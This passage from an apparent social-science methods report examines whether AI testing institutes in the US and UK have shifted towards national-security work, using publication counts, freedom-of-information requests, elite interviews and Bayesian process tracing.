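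The administration asked the companies to pause their AI-powered cryptography work. According to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the request came from the NSA, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The request became public on 3 December, when *The New York Times* reported it, a day after the NSA had publicly warned that some encryption was weaker than people believed. A researcher who dated the NSA's action from that report would be about two months late.

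OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They did not mention a request or a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like a polite objection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

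This statement is the strongest evidence that the government influenced what the companies disclosed, because they put their names to it. The evidence for the pause comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, while Reuters's sources say all three did.

Reuters also reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography, so enforcement by the NSA would be another transfer of authority from Commerce to an intelligence agency.

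If the NSA issued the rules as described, they would get at least four yeses under the coding rule. They would also meet Léonard's original criterion of being out of the ordinary, because governments have rarely required clearances for theoretical science. It is less certain that they would show the government treating AI in general as a threat, because codebreaking is the NSA's oldest function and American officials tried to control encryption software in the 1990s, long before AI could help with codebreaking.

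### AISI's position in the British government

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, posted their November letter to the prime minister on a website that still describes AISI as a research organisation within DSIT. AISI has no separate legal identity, so DSIT's most senior civil servant answers to Parliament for its spending. An organization chart would show AISI in the same department as when it had "safety" in its name.

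The institute's links to the centre of government have become more visible. A unit of DSIT would normally advise the technology secretary, but the letter of 29 November 2026 went straight to Andy Burnham, who read passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors warn that companies are using AI to build their next models and that it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

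The letter is probably less spontaneous than it looks. It is dated a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon the prime minister's office had published it alongside *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a call for humans to keep control of AI. Officials rarely turn unexpected advice into an international proposal overnight. The letter is good evidence that AISI has access to the prime minister, but it also helped to justify a policy that the prime minister's office had presumably already prepared.

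Under the coding rule, the letter would count as "other". A coder might mark yes for threat if they take the warning about self-improving AI to imply a large-scale danger to life. But the directors wrote to a prime minister who published their advice, and the passages Burnham read out mention no defence or intelligence partner. The head of government's office has formed closer ties with the testers in both countries, through a public letter in Britain and, if the Associated Press is right, through an unannounced arrangement in the United States.

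Burnham also plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Such committees bring ministers together to make joint decisions, with support from the Cabinet Office. AISI remains part of DSIT, but the committee gives the institute's findings another route to senior ministers. The Cabinet Office also announced Jade Leung's appointment as AISI's vice-chair in September. When the government publishes the committee's membership, it will be worth checking whether the defence and home secretaries attend regularly.

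It is harder to show that AISI's links to security bodies have grown. Narayan told Parliament that AISI works with the national security community, and AISI's interim director came from GCHQ and returned there. These links exist, but there is no earlier baseline to measure them against. No published mandate gives a British intelligence agency a power over AI testing like the one the NSA's director received in June.

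Memoranda of understanding record partnerships that an organization chart leaves out. In its March slides, NIST named AISI and three AI companies among the partners with which CAISI had such agreements. The slides give a single list of benefits for all the agreements, including access to unreleased models and confidential sharing of results, so it is unclear which apply to AISI. The texts of successive memoranda would be better evidence of securitization, especially if a later version named an intelligence agency or allowed classified exchanges.

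### Counting publications

Publication is easier to measure than authority because every report has a date. Evaluations of named models, research papers, guidance and news items need separate totals, since an institute can stop publishing one type and continue the others. If a change falls in the middle of a calendar quarter, that quarter's total mixes publications from before and after it, so it is better to count in 13-week periods on either side of the change.

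The table does this for the pause reported on 9 June 2026, using the two model evaluations that Budd's letter cites with dates.

| Period | Dated evaluations by the American centre |
|---|---|
| 9 September to 8 December 2025 | At least one (DeepSeek, 30 September) |
| 9 December 2025 to 9 March 2026 | None cited |
| 10 March to 8 June 2026 | At least one (DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May) |
| 9 June to 7 September 2026 | None, according to the Associated Press |
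| 8 September to 7 December 2026 | None by 8 November, according to the Associated Press |

Budd gave only examples, so the counts before June are minimums. Archived copies of NIST's news pages would give a full count and show any reports that NIST later removed.

These dates alone would not prove that anything had changed. The two evaluations are 213 days apart, and by 5 December 2026, 218 days had passed since the second. NIST's budget request lists four rapid evaluation reports a year as normal. If reports appear at random at that rate, two are expected in six months, and the probability of none is e⁻², or about 14%. At the eight a year that NIST promised for 2027, the probability would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%. With so few reports, a six-month gap is only suggestive by itself, but it is convincing here because it follows a reported instruction to stop.

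The centre kept publishing after its name changed in June 2025. It had published work on attacks against AI agents that January, as the AI Safety Institute, and it published the first DeepSeek evaluation less than four months after becoming CAISI. NIST has also issued draft guidance under the CAISSI name since June 2026, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" fits its evaluations better than its standards work.

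The number of published reports is also a poor measure of how much testing takes place. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI published only about four reports a year, so most of those evaluations must have stayed private even before the pause. The June instruction stopped the public reports of a programme that was already largely confidential.

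AISI was still promoting its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on its website at the end of November 2026, so it has not stopped publishing. A full count of the British institute's publications would start before its name changed in February 2025 and include each item once, since some, like the November letter, appear on both AISI's website and the government's. The total should be divided by the number of technical staff, because an institute that doubles in size and publishes the same number of papers has become less open. The count should also record each paper's subject. If AISI began to brief officials privately on cyberattacks and wrote more papers on chatbots' social effects, the total could stay level even though the security work was no longer public.

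## Freedom-of-information requests and interviews with officials

Counts of publications miss private briefings, but someone has usually kept the slides or a calendar entry, which researchers can request under freedom-of-information law. Researchers can also ask the people who attended for interviews. Both methods depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the information, and officials have the most reason to refuse when the work is sensitive.

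In October 2026 the US government withheld every page of the records it had found on its scheme for reviewing AI models before release, but the list of what it withheld still revealed a good deal. British requests about AISI have produced smaller answers, some of them useful, and there is less evidence from interviews.

### How the two laws work

The American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and 10 calendar days to decide whether to handle an urgent request ahead of others. A requester who gets a refusal, or no answer, can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court the agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

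Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also sets a limit of 20 working days. It gives a right to information rather than to records, so a requester can ask a question. Departments can refuse if finding the answer would cost more than a limit long set at £600, or 24 hours of staff time at £25 an hour. After a refusal, the requester can ask for an internal review, which takes up to 40 working days in complex cases, according to the British Business Bank's *FOI Standard and Procedure*. The requester can then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for free, and after that appeal to a tribunal. This is much cheaper than an American lawsuit, but it doesn't normally produce an index.

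| Ground for refusal | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1 (classified information) | Section 24 |
| Links to intelligence bodies | No general exemption | Section 23 |
| Secrecy required by another law | Exemption 3 | Section 44 |
| Commercial secrets | Exemption 4 | Section 43 |
| Internal deliberation | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 |
| Personal information | Exemption 6 | Section 40 |

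Of the two British security exemptions, section 24 requires officials to show that they need to withhold the information to safeguard national security, and then to weigh the public interest in releasing it. Section 23 doesn't require them to weigh the public interest. It covers anything that a listed security body supplied "directly or indirectly", or that relates to such a body, as The National Archives explained in refusing one request.

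### How work can move out of reach

GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 are not public authorities under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, so nobody can use it to request their records. AISI is part of a government department and has to answer requests. If ministers transferred AISI's cyber tests to GCHQ, the Act would not cover new records of the tests.

Even without a transfer, section 23 is likely to cover many of AISI's own files on any project it runs with GCHQ. The more closely the institute works with intelligence agencies, the fewer of its records a researcher can obtain, so released documents will tend to make AISI look more civilian than it is.

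The AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office in 2026, but it remained subject to the Freedom of Information Act. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet published on 22 July, announced the move and the transfer of DSIT's functions to other departments. The government's web page for AISI now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent, although the institute's separate website still placed it in DSIT in November. An organization chart would therefore show a substantial change in AISI's position, but a researcher who relied on the institute's website would have missed it.

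The move looks more like centralization than securitization. The government said it wanted to direct AI strategy from the centre of government and speed up the use of AI in the civil service. In the same reorganization, it moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for threats to national security, from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

In the United States, the NSA and the CIA have to answer freedom-of-information requests, but other statutes protect much of what they hold. The NSA's statute, passed in 1959, covers its organization, functions and activities, so a request for the figures behind its reported billions in spending on AI testing would almost certainly fail. The CIA's protection is narrower. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Judge Howell ruled that the CIA could not use its statute to withhold information merely because staff might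 use that information in their work.

FOIA does not apply to the president's immediate staff, but it does apply to some White House offices, including those of the national cyber director and the science adviser. If officials at the American testing centre now report informally to a White House office, a researcher can use FOIA to request that office's copies of their communications only if the law covers that office. The centre's own copies are still NIST records, so FOIA applies to them.

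### What requesters have asked about the institutes

Simple factual questions have worked well. In September 2024 someone asked DSIT how much it had spent on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, and DSIT answered 18 days later that the summit had cost £27.7 million.

The same month, another requester asked five questions about an invitation-only conference that AISI was planning in San Francisco. DSIT replied within a week that the main guests would be staff of companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, and that guests would normally pay their own costs. It had not yet settled a budget for AISI's attendance. It refused to name the invitees because their names were personal data.

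The requester had also asked which organizations the guests would represent, but DSIT did not address that part. An organization's name is not normally personal data, so an internal review might have produced a list. This would have been the most useful item for a study of securitization, because it could have shown whether AISI had invited any defence or intelligence bodies.

In the United States, the journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST in April 2024 for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The exchange is on MuckRock, a site for filing and publishing requests, as Feathers (2024), *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*. NIST sent an interim batch of documents, and MuckRock lists the request as completed. Minutes are useful because officials write them at the time, mainly for each other, and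 they often record who attended and what they discussed.

Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, made a much broader request to NIST the following March. It asked for all communications between the institute's staff and any consortium member that contained any of several terms, including "misinformation". The consortium had started with more than 200 members, so the search could have covered a very large number of emails. A keyword search also picks up newsletters that contain the word and misses people who discussed the subject in other terms. Such a search is more useful for studying officials' vocabulary than their tasks.

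The wording of a request for a minister's ChatGPT history can affect whether it succeeds. DSIT rejected one request about Peter Kyle because separating official from other material in a particular file format would have exceeded the cost limit. It suggested a wording that it could answer from a different format. *New Scientist* obtained Kyle's prompts after limiting its request in a similar way, according to the consultancy SEC Newgate. However, DSIT refused a request for the official prompts of four other ministers as too burdensome.

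### The records on the American review framework

The June 2026 executive order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for government access to advanced AI models before release. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the scheme contained or who had seen it.

Four days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In its letter to the bureau, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework and for records of the companies involved and its legal basis. It also asked for records of the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which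 companies and government share information about software vulnerabilities.

The lawyer who sent the requests described the early responses in a sworn statement, El-Mallawany (2026), *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*. The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The science office would not accept a request as an attachment and asked for it in the body of an email. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not acknowledge theirs. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after the 10-day deadline for deciding whether to treat the requests as urgent had passed.

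Within two weeks of the lawsuit, the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026) put it in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

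The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, goes through the entries.

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
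| 28 messages to AI labs identifying "trusted partners" | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials were already telling labs which outside organizations could use unreleased models at least 36 days before the date on the framework that was supposed to govern this practice. This fits a CNBC report of 26 June, cited in Protect Democracy's request, that OpenAI was limiting new models to trusted partners because the government had asked it to.

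When asked for records of the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government identified only a draft order from before the president signed the final version. According to the index, the draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the search was thorough, these four bodies had no later document setting out the legal basis. But the search may have missed one, or another part of government, such as the NSA, may have had one.

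The government's reasons changed between August and October. El-Mallawany says the White House reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. By October, the government was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the text in the meantime, or the August remark may have been wrong or referred to only part of the framework. Asking for the classification date and the title of the official who made the decision might settle this without revealing any of the contents.

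Other claimed exemptions concern commerce as well as security. The government said the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists, and it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats. Under the coding rule, commercial secrecy alone would be coded "no" for secrecy, but the claim of classification makes it a "yes". The index mentions no threat and no defence or intelligence partner, so the records would still count as "other". A coder who saw the seven pages might well code them differently.

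### When a refusal is evidence

A refusal is evidence of security work only if it is more likely when such work exists than when it does not. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AISI runs a certain project with an intelligence agency. The researcher expects a late reply in 95% of cases if the project exists and in 90% if it does not, so a late reply raises the probability only to 51%. If the researcher expects a national security refusal in 60% of cases with the project and 20% without it, such a refusal raises the probability to 75%. These percentages are invented, but writing down estimates before sending the request makes it harder to treat whatever comes back as evidence of the project.

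Delay is especially weak evidence in the United States now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025 and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even simple requests.

| Response | Ordinary explanation | When it is more informative |
|---|---|---|
| No reply by the deadline | Backlog | Rarely |
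| Cost limit exceeded | The request was too broad | A much narrower request also fails |
| Personal data | The record contains names | The agency also withholds names of organizations |
| Commercial secrecy | A company supplied the material in confidence | The agency adds a security exemption |
| Section 24 or Exemption 1 | Sensitive details, or caution | The agency used to release similar records |
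| Section 23 alone | A security body is the source or subject | Usually, because it suggests a partner |
| Refusal to confirm or deny | Standard practice on intelligence | Rarely, because the agency gives the same answer whether or not records exist |

A section 23 refusal can be better evidence of a security body's involvement than a released document. If the Cabinet Office confirmed that it held minutes of a meeting on AI testing but withheld them under section 23 alone, that would suggest a security body had supplied some of the content or was discussed in them. British authorities can avoid revealing this by citing sections 23 and 24 as alternatives, without specifying which applies.

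A challenge can also narrow a national security refusal. DSIT first withheld two sets of information connected with the 2024 general election under section 24. During the investigation described in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), DSIT released one set and a redacted report from the other. The commissioner read the full report and accepted the remaining redactions. DSIT's first refusal was therefore too broad, though partly justified.

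Earlier disclosures can weaken a claim of secrecy. In the 2026 tribunal case *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the commissioner conceded that the titles of 26 Home Office reports were not exempt, because the department had already released those titles in 2019. The commissioner maintained that the other titles and the contents of all the reports were exempt. A researcher who expects a refusal could therefore request a dated list of titles as well as the reports, and check archived pages for anything already public.

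Officials sometimes cite both security and commercial grounds when they refuse a request. Army Technology asked which AI program was helping to analyse submissions to Britain's Strategic Defence Review. The review's secretariat refused, citing exemptions for defence, commercial interests and information it planned to publish later. Because the program was a tool for reading documents, the refusal shows how a defence body protects its own systems, but it is almost no evidence of whether that body regards AI as a threat.

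### A sample request

A good request asks for something that officials can find quickly, that contains no names or technical secrets, and that would help to decide between two explanations. For AISI, staff numbers by team from before and after the change of name would test Ian Hogarth's claim that it had focused on security from the start. The following request could go to the Cabinet Office:

> Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, please provide the number of full-time-equivalent staff in the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), in total and by team, on 31 January 2025, 31 January 2026 and 30 November 2026. Please use the team names used on each date. I do not need staff names, and "fewer than five" is enough for any team of that size. If you only have figures for a nearby date, please provide those and state the date. If another department holds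 the earlier figures, please tell me which one. If an exemption applies to part of the answer, please name it and release the rest.

The total headcount makes a partial refusal more informative. If the listed teams had 130 staff and the institute had 150, about 20 people would be in teams that the department did not want to identify. Officials may notice this and withhold the total too. The request also asks about team names rather than "security staff", because that phrase would let the department decide which staff count as security.

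A FOIA request should ask for an existing document, because few American agencies would compile numbers that no record already contains. A request could seek, for example, any written instruction that CAISI received between 1 and 12 June 2026 to pause publication of its model evaluations. NIST might cite Exemption 5 to withhold it, but that exemption mainly protects advice given before a decision, and an instruction that staff had to follow is closer to the decision itself. If NIST refused and the case reached court, an index of withheld records might give the instruction's date and sender, which could confirm or contradict the press account that White House officials had stopped the reports.

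### Choosing whom to interview

Documents often leave out why officials made a decision, or whether staff carried it out. Interviews can fill those gaps, but random sampling is a poor way to choose participants in a small institute, because only a few people will have negotiated with an intelligence agency and the sample could miss them all. Oisín Tansey argues more generally in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007) that researchers reconstructing events should choose interviewees for their part in those events.

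A researcher studying AISI could begin with a list of posts: the heads of the cyber, chemical and biological, loss-of-control and society teams before and after February 2025, and the officials elsewhere in government who received the teams' results. Interviewees can suggest others, but people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views, so it is safer to start with several people who don't work together.

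Former staff are easier to reach than current staff and usually freer to talk, but they may have left because they disliked the changes the researcher is asking about. Suppose an institute had 100 staff, of whom 20 have left. If 14 of those who left and 24 of the 80 who stayed think the work moved towards security, then 38% of the whole group hold that view. A researcher who interviews all 20 former staff and 10 typical current staff will hear it from 17 of 30 people, or 57%. Giving more weight to the current staff's answers would correct the proportions, but it can't account for the views of people who refuse to be interviewed.

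The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a former official who now sells AI testing to governments has a commercial reason to describe the threat as serious. People who still hold clearances may avoid discussing security work, so a study could undercount it even if every interviewee answered honestly. Former staff have little first-hand knowledge of what happened after they left, so the researcher should record each person's dates of employment next to every claim.

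Anonymity is difficult to protect at a centre as small as the American one, where "a former cyber specialist who left in the summer" could identify someone to every colleague. It is better to agree with each participant on a vaguer description, such as "a former technical employee", and to let them check it before publication. The researcher should also settle in writing what "background" and "off the record" mean, because journalists, academics and officials use these terms differently.

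### Questions about tasks before labels

A question such as "How did the new focus on national security affect your work?" assumes the answer. It also invites the official explanation of the new name, which the researcher can already find in a press release. Questions about particular weeks and pieces of work are harder to answer with a slogan:

1. What did you work on during your last full week in January 2025?
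2. Who asked for that work, and who received the results?
3. Where had you or your colleagues learned the methods you used?
4. What were you unable to discuss with other teams?
5. By January 2026, which of these tasks had stopped, and what had replaced them?
6. Did the change of name make any difference to your work?

The second, third and fourth questions cover the partner, audience, tool and secrecy categories of the coding rule without mentioning those categories. The name comes up only at the end, so it doesn't shape the earlier answers. Participants can check their diaries for the weeks in question, which is useful because people tend to remember a gradual change as a sudden one once it has a public date.

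Some participants will say they cannot answer the fourth question. Researchers should record this as a missing answer, not a yes, because an employee may be protecting a company's secrets or simply being careful.

### Studies of security bureaucracies

Didier Bigo's research on European border control shows why such questions are worthwhile. *The (in)securitization practices of the three universes of EU border control* draws on empirical observation of three professional groups: the military and navy, border guards and police, and database analysts. Each group understood border control through its own routines, which involved deterrence and force for the military, interrogation and detention for the police, and profiling travellers for the analysts. Bigo concluded that such routines matter more than the language people use to justify them.

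AISI's staff also come from different professions. They might all describe a test as "cyber evaluation" while one thinks of it as research on a product and another as preparation for an attack. Interviewing only the research staff would miss this difference.

Rob Johnston's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005) is a much larger study of a comparable bureaucracy. Johnston carried out nearly 500 interviews, mostly with people in the intelligence agencies, observed analysts at work and held focus groups. He found that pressure to produce frequent reports left analysts little time for deeper research, and that secrecy limited their use of outside knowledge. Few independent researchers could repeat the study, because it depended on the CIA's support and the access it gave him. He also studied how analysts worked rather than how an issue came to be treated as a threat.

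Most interviews about the American testing centre have been conducted for narrower purposes. The interviews behind IFP's staffing estimate can help explain a budget but can't show whether the centre's existing work had changed.

### A story from two anonymous officials

The Associated Press story about the centre's informal reporting to a White House office, carried by ABC News, relies on two former government officials who knew about "ongoing conversations". They asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. That reason is plausible, and it suggests that at least some of what they knew came from people still at the centre.

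The headline says staff "are reporting to the White House", which goes further than the article's statement that officials "recently were asked to informally report". If accurate, the two sources' accounts establish that someone made this request, but not whether the centre's officials complied, how often they reported, or whether anyone altered a finding. Critics, not the two sources, raised the fear that political staff might alter findings.

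Two sources are better than one only if they learned the facts separately. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If both heard the story from the same current employee, that chance stays close to 20%. The article does not explain how either source knew. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, which is weak evidence either way.

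Checking the article's other claims helps only a little. It puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies about $80 million for AISI, close to the figure IFP's comparison suggests. But the article dates Congress's first questions about the missing reports to August, although Senator Budd's letter is dated 26 June. The August date may refer to a separate inquiry, and a small error would not discredit the reporting on the White House, but the discrepancy is a reason not to date events from this article alone.

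Even if the account is entirely accurate, it is weak evidence of securitization. The coding rule does not count a White House office as a defence, intelligence or police body, and a president's staff might want to supervise AI testing either because they fear cyberattacks or because they want to avoid embarrassing American companies.

A narrow FOIA request could test the two officials' account. NIST should have calendar entries for the centre's acting director, and the request could ask for those from October and November 2026 that include anyone from the White House. Entries showing a weekly meeting would support the account without identifying the officials. The account would be less likely if no such meeting appeared, though people who report informally may do so by telephone.

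## Combining the sources and testing other explanations

Calendar entries could confirm that the American centre's staff meet White House officials every week, but they would not show why the meetings began. Similarly, most records can show that AI risk work changed but not why, because several explanations fit the change equally well.

Process tracing is a method for choosing between competing explanations of a single case. The researcher works out what steps each explanation implies, such as who must have told whom what and when, and then looks for evidence of those steps. According to *'Securitization' revisited*, supporters of process tracing accept that discourse analysis can show whether an issue became a security matter, but argue that their method is better at showing why and when.

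The researcher first describes the organization at several points in time. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) compares this to taking good snapshots at a series of moments, since nobody can explain a change without knowing what came before and after it. For AISI, the snapshots could cover money, staff, contracts and reporting lines in January 2025, just before the name changed, and again a year later. The researcher then puts the decisions made between those dates in chronological order.

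### Four explanations and what they predict

As a rival explanation, securitization means that declarations of threat or the habits of security agencies changed the work more than the danger alone would have. The usual definition is too broad for this test because it also covers a government that hands a real danger to its intelligence agencies, so securitization and a response to real danger can both be true. In *Tracing and explaining securitization*, Robinson (2017) used interviews and unpublished or official reports to make a similar argument about the Sun Sea, a Thai cargo ship that carried Sri Lankan asylum-seekers to Canada. Robinson argues that the existing ideas of security organizations steered officials towards treating the case as a security matter.

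A second possibility is that AI models became much better at cyberattacks or biology, and officials reacted as they would to any new danger. If so, changes should come after test results or model releases and be greatest in the fields where models improved.

Officials may have relabelled existing work as security to protect it from politicians who disliked "AI safety". If so, the wording should change soon after a change of government or a threat to the budget, while the tasks, people and suppliers stay much the same.

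Finally, agencies may simply be competing for money and control in a growing field. If so, changes should follow budget rounds, new leaders and reorganizations. Officials may still talk about threats, because doing so helps them win money. Outside lobbying can also produce these changes. ABC News reports that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, perhaps because it preferred a tester it already worked with.

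| Explanation | Money | Staff | Contracts | Reporting lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Rises after declarations of threat or the arrival of security staff; pays for secret or joint work | Clearances spread beyond cyber and biology | Defence or intelligence partners appear | Security bodies gain control |
| Capability growth | Rises after new test results, mainly for the abilities that improved | More specialists in those fields | More tests in those fields | Change only if existing testers lack expertise or access |
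| Relabelling | Stays level, with new wording after a political change | Same people, new titles | Same suppliers and tasks | Stay the same |
| Budgets and rivalry | Follows budget rounds; one agency may gain at another's expense | Agencies borrow or poach each other's staff | Agencies buy overlapping tests | Change after a dispute or a new appointment |

Some of these predictions distinguish between the explanations much better than others. A larger budget fits three of the four explanations, but clearance requirements outside cyber and biology would be hard to explain except by securitization.

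Comparing countries also helps test other explanations, such as capability growth. British and American officials face the same leading models, so capability growth should push both governments in a similar direction at about the same time. If only one government gives control to an intelligence agency, something else must explain the difference. This comparison is weaker if the other government has secretly done the same.

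Several explanations may be partly true. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier adopts the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest treating each mixture of explanations as a separate hypothesis. For presidents who break protectionist promises, they distinguish five possibilities, from acting mainly in voters' interests to acting mainly for private gain, with three mixtures in between. A study of AI could include the hypothesis that capability growth created the work and rivalry between agencies determined which of them got it.

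### Evidence an explanation must pass

Collier sorts evidence by how much finding it supports an explanation and how much not finding it weakens that explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing proves little because rival explanations may pass too. Smoking-gun evidence would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, so finding it is strong support, while not finding it weakens the explanation only modestly. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a slight difference either way, and a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

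Timing provides a hoop test for capability growth as an explanation, because officials cannot respond to an ability they do not know about or expect. The 2027 budget request predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the claim that these models caused the requested increase fails the test. By IFP's account, within days of the models' release the White House set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a meeting, so the explanation passes the test for these events.

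Officials may have written the request in anticipation, which would be consistent with the capability explanation. IFP describes more than a year of warnings, but it also calls the government largely unprepared and says that CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Timing can't disprove an explanation that treats every early decision as anticipation and every late one as a response. For a fair test, a researcher would need to know what the officials had heard when they wrote the request, for example from a dated briefing.

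A smoking gun for relabelling might be an email from a manager, sent before the new name took effect, telling staff that their projects would continue and that the name would protect them. Not finding one would be only weak evidence against relabelling, since a sensible manager might prefer to say this in person. A mention of national security in a job posting is only a straw in the wind because officials could have added it under any of the four explanations. A decision paper that gave the reasons for a change and the options officials had rejected might come close to being doubly decisive, though officials sometimes leave out their real reasons and record more respectable ones.

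Fairfield and Charman would drop these categories because evidence varies by degree. They also warn against testing an explanation only against its own negation. In their example, police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is fairly likely to be there if a bitter ex-spouse committed the murder and framed the suspect, but unlikely if a stranger did it. "The suspect is innocent" covers both cases, so nobody can say how likely it makes the glove. "AI risk work was not securitized" has the same defect because it also covers different explanations.

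### A worked example

Suppose a government replaces "safety" with "security" in an institute's name. The institute's work may also have moved towards security, or only the label may have changed. All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher with no reason to prefer either hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 1.

The researcher then finds threat language in the institute's next budget and learns that the institute has stopped publishing its evaluations. As with a refused information request, the researcher estimates how likely each finding would be under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is the estimate for changed work divided by the estimate for a changed label.

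| Finding | Probability if the work changed | Probability if only the label changed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat language in the budget | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Halted publication | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 6.7

Odds of 6.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.7 ÷ 7.7, or 87%, that the work changed.

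Most of that increase comes from the halted publication. Threat language alone would raise the probability only from 50% to 57%, because an institute that changed only its label also has reason to talk about threats. If the institute had used the same language but kept publishing, the probability would have fallen to 43%, since continued publication is more likely if only the label changed (0.9, against 0.5 otherwise).

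Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The two findings together come to only about 8 decibels, well short of that threshold.

The first assumption to question in the 87% estimate is the 10% chance that a merely relabelled institute would halt publication. If that chance were 25%, perhaps because staff were leaving, the final probability would be 73%. An institute that normally publishes four reports a year has about a 14% chance of a six-month gap by luck alone, so 10% would be too low unless the researcher also had evidence of an instruction to stop.

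Leaving out a rival explanation distorts the result even more. Suppose the researcher adds the hypothesis that another agency took control of the institute to win a dispute, and gives all three hypotheses equal starting probabilities. Under the new hypothesis, threat language has a probability of 0.6 and halted publication has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the two probabilities under each hypothesis gives 0.40 if the work changed, 0.06 if only the label did and 0.30 for the dispute. The probability that the work changed falls from 87% to 53% (0.40 ÷ 0.76) because much of the same evidence fits the dispute almost as well.

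Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are quite arbitrary, but they think the exercise can show where two scholars disagree. A cautious researcher could publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers choose their own starting odds.

### Evidence with a common origin

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, under each hypothesis, finding threat language does not change the probability of a halt, but often it does. Suppose that a merely relabelled institute stops publishing only when a political appointee takes over its public statements, and that the appointee always adds threat language. The overall probability of threat language is still 0.6 and that of a halt is still 0.1, but every halt comes with threat language. Finding threat language therefore raises the probability of a halt from 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17.

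If the two findings remain unrelated when the work really changed, the likelihood ratio for the halt drops from 5 to 3, so the halt still adds information, but less than it did under simple multiplication. The combined odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

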